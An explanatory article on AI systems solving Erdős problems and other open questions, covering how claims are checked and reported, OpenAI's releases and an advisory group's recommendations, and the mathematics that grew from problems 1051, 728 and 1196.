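Readers can look up what a claim amounts to in Terence Tao's public register of AI contributions, which separates new solutions from literature searches and formalizations. The register comes with warnings against using it to rank AI systems, because the problems vary enormously in difficulty, a problem listed as open may turn out to have been solved already, and people are more likely to report successes than failures.

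To help correct that last bias, the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili began publishing a record of failed attempts. Others can see what has already been tried, and readers can better judge the next claim from the same system, because the chance that a checked proof is right depends on how often the system fails. With the checker from the earlier example, 90% of the proofs that pass are right if half of the system's drafts are right, but only 16% are right if one draft in 50 is.

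Companies have often not said how many problems they attempted. When OpenAI published ten solutions in August 2026, it said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. In October, OpenAI did give the number of problems attempted, which implies that about 6% ended in a claimed full solution.

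This percentage is limited because it describes prominent problems and a model that outsiders cannot test, and it counts solutions that nobody had independently confirmed. Leech and colleagues contrast the result, 372 of 4,000 on the most generous count, with a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two rates may come from different sets of problems, so readers need to know how the company chose the problems as well as how many there were.

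### The Advisory Group's recommendations

AGMAI formed in September 2026, after a public dispute about how AI companies were treating mathematics. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, had signed an open letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), they argued that AI companies racing to settle open questions were endangering the purpose of mathematics.

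OpenAI then approached some mathematicians about an external advisory board. They and the company agreed to create an independent group instead, and the mathematicians invited others to join. The nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. AGMAI accepts no payment and has no power over any company's decisions.

Some mathematicians doubted the group's independence. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, replied that OpenAI had not contacted all the members, that nobody outside the group takes part in its conversations, and that the members had signed nothing limiting their public statements except ordinary confidentiality requirements. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, provides the group with technical support.

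The group asked mathematicians how companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations of 29 September depend on whether a person understands the proof. If a mathematician fully understands the proof and takes responsibility for it, the group recommends that this person publicize it as usual, by posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If nobody understands the proof yet, the group wants the company to do much more before and after the release.

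The company should search the literature for related ideas, and cite the papers that introduced them even if its model found the ideas independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof in the style of a normal paper, with a clear introduction and precise statements. AGMAI explicitly assigns this work to the companies, since language models make it easy to improve a first draft.

OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice for its release a week later. It followed some recommendations only partly and rejected one.

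| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's response in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Refused |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for every result | Published prompts and summaries for ten results, and estimates of the computing used |
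| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean proofs for some results and promised more |
| Report failures on comparable problems and explain how it chose the problems | Published figures on the number of problems attempted |
| Cite related ideas and write readable papers | Promised to improve citations and exposition in future releases |
| Fund work on understanding the results, with independent institutions deciding who gets the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

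The missing citations and poor exposition are probably the most serious of these shortfalls for readers trying to cope with the 722 manuscripts, because every specialist who opens a badly written paper has to do work that the company could have done once. Publishing only ten prompts matters more to people who want to know how much human guidance the model received.

The refusal is part of a larger disagreement over internal models. AGMAI argued that using them "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI replied that it needs to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for those fields, and that it was working to release the model responsibly.

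Releasing the model would address the complaint about unequal access, but it would probably lead to more wrong solutions. One company now decides when to publish its model's proofs, and it can check them all. If the model were public, thousands of people could each send out a few drafts, and no one would be responsible for checking all of them. Mathematicians who want equal access therefore have more reason to agree on what a claimed proof must include.

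The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release itself, writing that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that many people mocked this sentence and that the association doesn't represent mathematicians as a whole. He compares the objection to G. H. Hardy asking who had wanted Ramanujan's strange new identities. But he thinks mathematicians and computer scientists should press AI companies hard to behave better.

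Hardy received some pages of identities from one person and could choose whether to read them. The October release, however, covered most areas of mathematics at once, and specialists can hardly ignore it if it includes their main problem. It is fair to complain about a company that publishes unfinished work and leaves unpaid readers to find the mistakes, though the association's sentence is a poor argument against solving problems.

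### Do the rules shut out amateurs?

Rules that keep out wrong solutions may also keep out the people who found many of the early AI solutions. Liam Price can't verify his own results, Kevin Barreto was still an undergraduate when they solved problem 728, and Ping Nie, who obtained the Manin constant proof, had no training in number theory. If every author had to understand the whole proof and find an established mathematician to vouch for them, some of these results might never have reached anyone.

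AGMAI addressed its demands to AI companies, so they don't directly affect amateurs. But arXiv's endorsement requirement and the custom that authors understand their papers do affect them. An amateur can meet both by working with someone who knows the field, but only if they know the right person. Price, for example, works with Barreto, who finds mathematicians to read Price's solutions.

Bloom's forum is easier to join. Quanta Magazine reports that when Wouter van Doorn posted his progress on problem 1102 there, another user replied the same day. If the site accepted contributions only from academics, amateurs would lose the chance of such a quick reply, even for work that, like van Doorn's, didn't involve AI.

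Requiring a formal proof is the fairest of the strict rules, because Lean checks every proof the same way, no matter who submitted it. Nobody had to trust Barreto's or Price's credentials to accept that their formal proof for problem 728 was valid. Many hobbyists, though not all, can also afford to produce a formal proof, but Barreto and Price relied on donated subscriptions.

The rule is hardest on an amateur with an informal proof in a field that Mathlib barely covers. A professional can ask a colleague to read such a proof, but an amateur has no easy way to show that it deserves a reader. Until formal libraries cover more of these fields, forums and volunteer readers will have to make exceptions, even though some will waste their time.

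## What has mathematics gained from these answers?

Experts have little time to check proofs, so it matters how useful a verified answer is. A bare yes or no to an obscure question may have no further use. A proof is more useful if it leads people to new results, as happened after AI systems solved Erdős problems 1051, 728 and 1196.

### What people added to problems 1051 and 728

Aletheia solved problem 1051 by showing that the sum of the fractions 1/(*a*ₙ*a*ₙ₊₁) is irrational if *a*ₙ is eventually at least *c*^(2ⁿ) for some *c* greater than 1. Barreto and colleagues noticed that the proof relied on rough estimates, such as replacing 1.7 with 2, and looked for a stronger theorem. They proved that the sum is still irrational if the 2 in *c*^(2ⁿ) is replaced with any number above the golden ratio (about 1.618).

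The golden ratio comes from a comparison inside the proof. The argument works if *a*ₙ*a*ₙ₊₁ eventually far exceeds the product of the first *n* terms. When *a*ₙ grows like *c*^(*g*ⁿ), this means comparing the exponents *g*ⁿ + *g*ⁿ⁺¹ and *g* + *g*² + … + *g*ⁿ. For *g* = 2, the first is 3 · 2ⁿ and the second is just under 2 · 2ⁿ, so the condition holds easily. At the golden ratio the two are almost equal, and the argument fails. The theorem fails there too, because Barreto and colleagues found sequences growing at exactly this rate whose sums are rational. Erdős and Graham had also asked for the strongest theorem of this kind, and this result largely answers them.

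After the human authors lowered the growth rate, Gemini Deep Think proposed a more general theorem and proved it with Aletheia. The authors then found the counterexamples, weakened the theorem's conditions further and wrote the paper themselves.

Problem 728 led to a five-page note in the journal *Integers*. The AI proof had shown that C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*) for infinitely many *m*, with *k* as large as any chosen multiple of log *m*. Pomerance proved that this holds for almost every *m*, and for all *k* up to exp(0.8√log *m*). If *m* has 44 digits, for example, log *m* is about 100 and Pomerance's limit is nearly 3,000. He also showed that *k* must stay below every fixed power of *m* for the result to hold for almost every *m*, so the true limit lies somewhere between these two bounds.

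Pomerance's note adapts his own 2015 argument, so the AI's main contribution here was to give an expert a reason to return to it. Two papers by others cited the note in June: *Prime-Power Rarefaction and a Density-One Lower Bound for Erdős Problem 400* (2026), which also cited Sothanaphan's account of the AI proof, and *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 731 under Dyadic Regularity* (2026).

### Problem 1196: a new method for primitive sets

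Erdős gave each primitive set (one where no member divides another) a score by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) over its members *a*. The set 2, 5, 9 and 21, for example, scores about 0.91. The set of all primes scores about 1.637, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved in 2022 that no primitive set scores higher.

Problem 1196 is a 1966 conjecture by Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi that if every member of a primitive set is at least *x*, the highest possible score approaches 1 as *x* grows. The limit can't be lower than 1, because the numbers with exactly *k* prime factors form a primitive set whose score tends to 1 as *k* increases. Lichtman had proved an upper bound of about 1.399, but according to Scientific American he got stuck trying to lower it to 1.

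Liam Price knew none of this when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on 13 April 2026. A reader copied his prompt into *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a discussion started by pr337h4m. In the prompt, Price told the model not to search the internet and described the task as a test of how well it could produce "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs". He asked for a complete proof or disproof and ended by reminding the model that the argument might need creative elements, but he did not mention that the problem was open. The model returned a proof after 80 minutes.

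Lichtman called the raw text "quite poor", and an expert had to work out what it meant, but the idea was good. Tao told Scientific American that the people who had studied the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) explains that they had started by restating the problem in terms of probability. GPT-5.4 Pro kept to whole numbers, yet its proof contained a link to probability that they had missed. Lichtman compared it to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

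That link is easiest to see in one of the later versions, from *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). It uses a chain of numbers that starts at 1 and grows by repeated multiplication by randomly chosen numbers, so each number divides the next. A primitive set can contain at most one number from such a chain, so the probabilities that the chain passes through each member of the set add up to at most 1. If the chain passes through every large *n* with a probability close to 1/(*n* log *n*), the score of a primitive set of large numbers can be only slightly above 1, as the conjecture says.

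Finding a chain with these probabilities is the hard part. Its steps are easier to describe in reverse, as divisions. Earlier researchers had, in effect, always divided by the largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. Reversed, this rule gives a chain that is more likely to pass through numbers whose prime factors are all small. Its probability of passing through some other numbers is too low by a factor of about 1.78, so the simplest form of the argument gives an upper limit of 1.78 instead of 1.

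The new proof in effect chooses the divisor at random from the prime powers that divide *n*, giving each power of a prime *p* probability log *p* / log *n*. From 12, the chain divides by 2 or by 4 with probability 28% each, and by 3 with probability 44%. The probabilities add up to 100% because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. Number theorists have long known these weights as the von Mangoldt function, but nobody had used them for this kind of problem. The reversed chain passes through each large *n* with probability close to 1/(*n* log *n*), whatever the prime factors of *n* are. The score is therefore at most 1 plus a constant divided by log *x*.

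Nobody knows how the model arrived at these weights. In the comments on Bloom's page, *Erdős Problem #1196*, one mathematician who read the published summary of the model's reasoning described many dead ends in it. The model considered random chains early on, dropped them, looked for counterexamples and then returned to random chains. The von Mangoldt function never appears in the summary. Another commenter saw a structural reason why these weights work where similar ones fail, but suspected that the model had needed some luck to find them.

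### What the method settled next

The paper by Alexeev and colleagues appeared three weeks after Price's prompt. Its eight authors include Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao. Besides problem 1196, they used the method to settle three open questions:

- Problem 1217, also from 1966, concerns endless chains inside a given set, each number dividing the next. If the set is large enough in a certain sense, the random chain meets it often on average. With an extra estimate to control unusual chains, it follows that some particular chain meets it at least that often.
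- A revised form of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin concerns numbers built only from chosen odd primes. Among primitive sets of such numbers with at least *k* prime factors each, the highest score belongs to the set of all those with exactly *k*.
- No primitive set of even numbers scores higher than the number 2 does alone, which is about 0.72. Lichtman had proved the corresponding statement for every odd prime.

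The method also gave a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem about the primes. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proofs for problems 1196 and 1217 on its own, while people and AI shared the work on the other results. Przemek Chojecki, using GPT-5.4, then answered problem 858 with a similar method, and other mathematicians found versions for polynomials and permutations. The method has limits, and problem 143, a similar question about real numbers, remains difficult because real numbers have no useful notion of one dividing another.

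In his blog post on the paper, also called *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), Tao distinguishes between producing a proof, verifying it and digesting it. Digesting a proof means explaining it and relating it to past and future work. For problem 1196, AI tools made production and verification extremely fast. Digestion was slower and needed experts, and it produced most of the further results.

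This is the best example so far of an AI answer to a little-known problem leading to new mathematics. But the problem was only partly neglected. Tao calls it one of the best-known open problems about primitive sets, and several people had published partial results, so specialists were ready to recognise a new idea.

### How significant are the results?

Recognition came even faster for the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946 and mathematicians had studied heavily. When OpenAI announced its model's disproof on 20 May 2026, nine leading mathematicians published comments alongside it. One of them, Timothy Gowers, said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, "without any hesitation", according to Quanta Magazine. Within weeks, people had substantially improved the result. Four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, used related techniques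 to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which says that a set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. With a neglected problem, someone first has to find out whether the proof contains a new idea and whether anyone else needs it.

Mathematics gained little from most of the early solutions. In January, Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five solutions they then believed to be new was worth a research paper by itself. Their judgment is convincing because they had the most reason to praise the results. However, the solution to problem 1051 did lead to a research paper after people generalized it.

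Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was also relatively unimpressed. He told Castelvecchi that problem 1196 was "reasonably interesting", unlike the Erdős problems AI had solved in the preceding months. In an interview for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he said that models had not really succeeded on problems that require creativity. He doubted that finding lemmas faster speeds up research much if good ideas still take as long to find. The unit distance disproof makes his remark about creativity hard to maintain for the strongest models, but the remark still describes most of the solutions from winter 2025–26. Litt did think, though, that the sceptics were wrong about what AI would eventually do.

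One argument for a higher estimate is that experts are scarce. A problem may be easy for the right expert, but nobody can find that person for each of 700 problems and persuade them all to spend an afternoon. An AI system can try all 700. Whether this saves time overall depends on how much work the checking takes. Checking took a large team for Aletheia's 13 useful answers. The saving is clearest when a proof is short or comes with a Lean version.

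Solving the easy problems also helps to identify the hard ones, as Bloom hoped when he started his site. If AI systems repeatedly fail to solve a neglected problem, that can be evidence that it is hard. The evidence is modest, since a newer model or one with a larger budget might succeed, but it may be the only kind available for an obscure problem.

### Fewer problems to work on

Noga Alon of Princeton University, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. He still expects many good mathematicians, perhaps most, to use AI.

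Wouter van Doorn takes an idea from a language model, works on it until he understands it, and then simplifies and generalizes it. He says AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers, but that his final proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. He used to work alone, but now people write to him with ideas and ask him to collaborate.

Such combined work is common. According to *From Solvers to Research*, by the end of June 2026 the public register of AI contributions listed 116 Erdős problems on which people had worked with AI and played a significant part. It listed 57 on which AI had worked with little human involvement and nobody had found comparable earlier work.

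In September 2026, Tao warned that AI was using up good open problems faster than people could pose new ones. A fruitful problem can sustain a research project for years, but by that September even a rumour that someone was working on one could set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the project reached its potential. Mathematicians might respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would reverse a centuries-old tradition of sharing them.

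The steady number of unresolved Erdős problems doesn't rule out a shortage, because Bloom kept adding old questions to his site, many of them obscure. His 68 harder problems are a better guide to the kind Tao is worried about. People and AI systems solved a quarter of them between August and the end of October, but the rest are presumably harder, so that pace may not last.

Tao proposed marking some problems "analysis-required", so that a bare answer would earn little credit. For problem 1196, this would have shifted credit from the 80-minute proof to the work of understanding it, from which mathematicians gained most. The label would not deter a company that only wants to test its model. Someone would also have to know in advance which problems deserve it. Lichtman might have marked this one, because he had suspected since graduate school that the questions about primitive sets were connected,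 but a problem that nobody has studied has no such expert to mark it.
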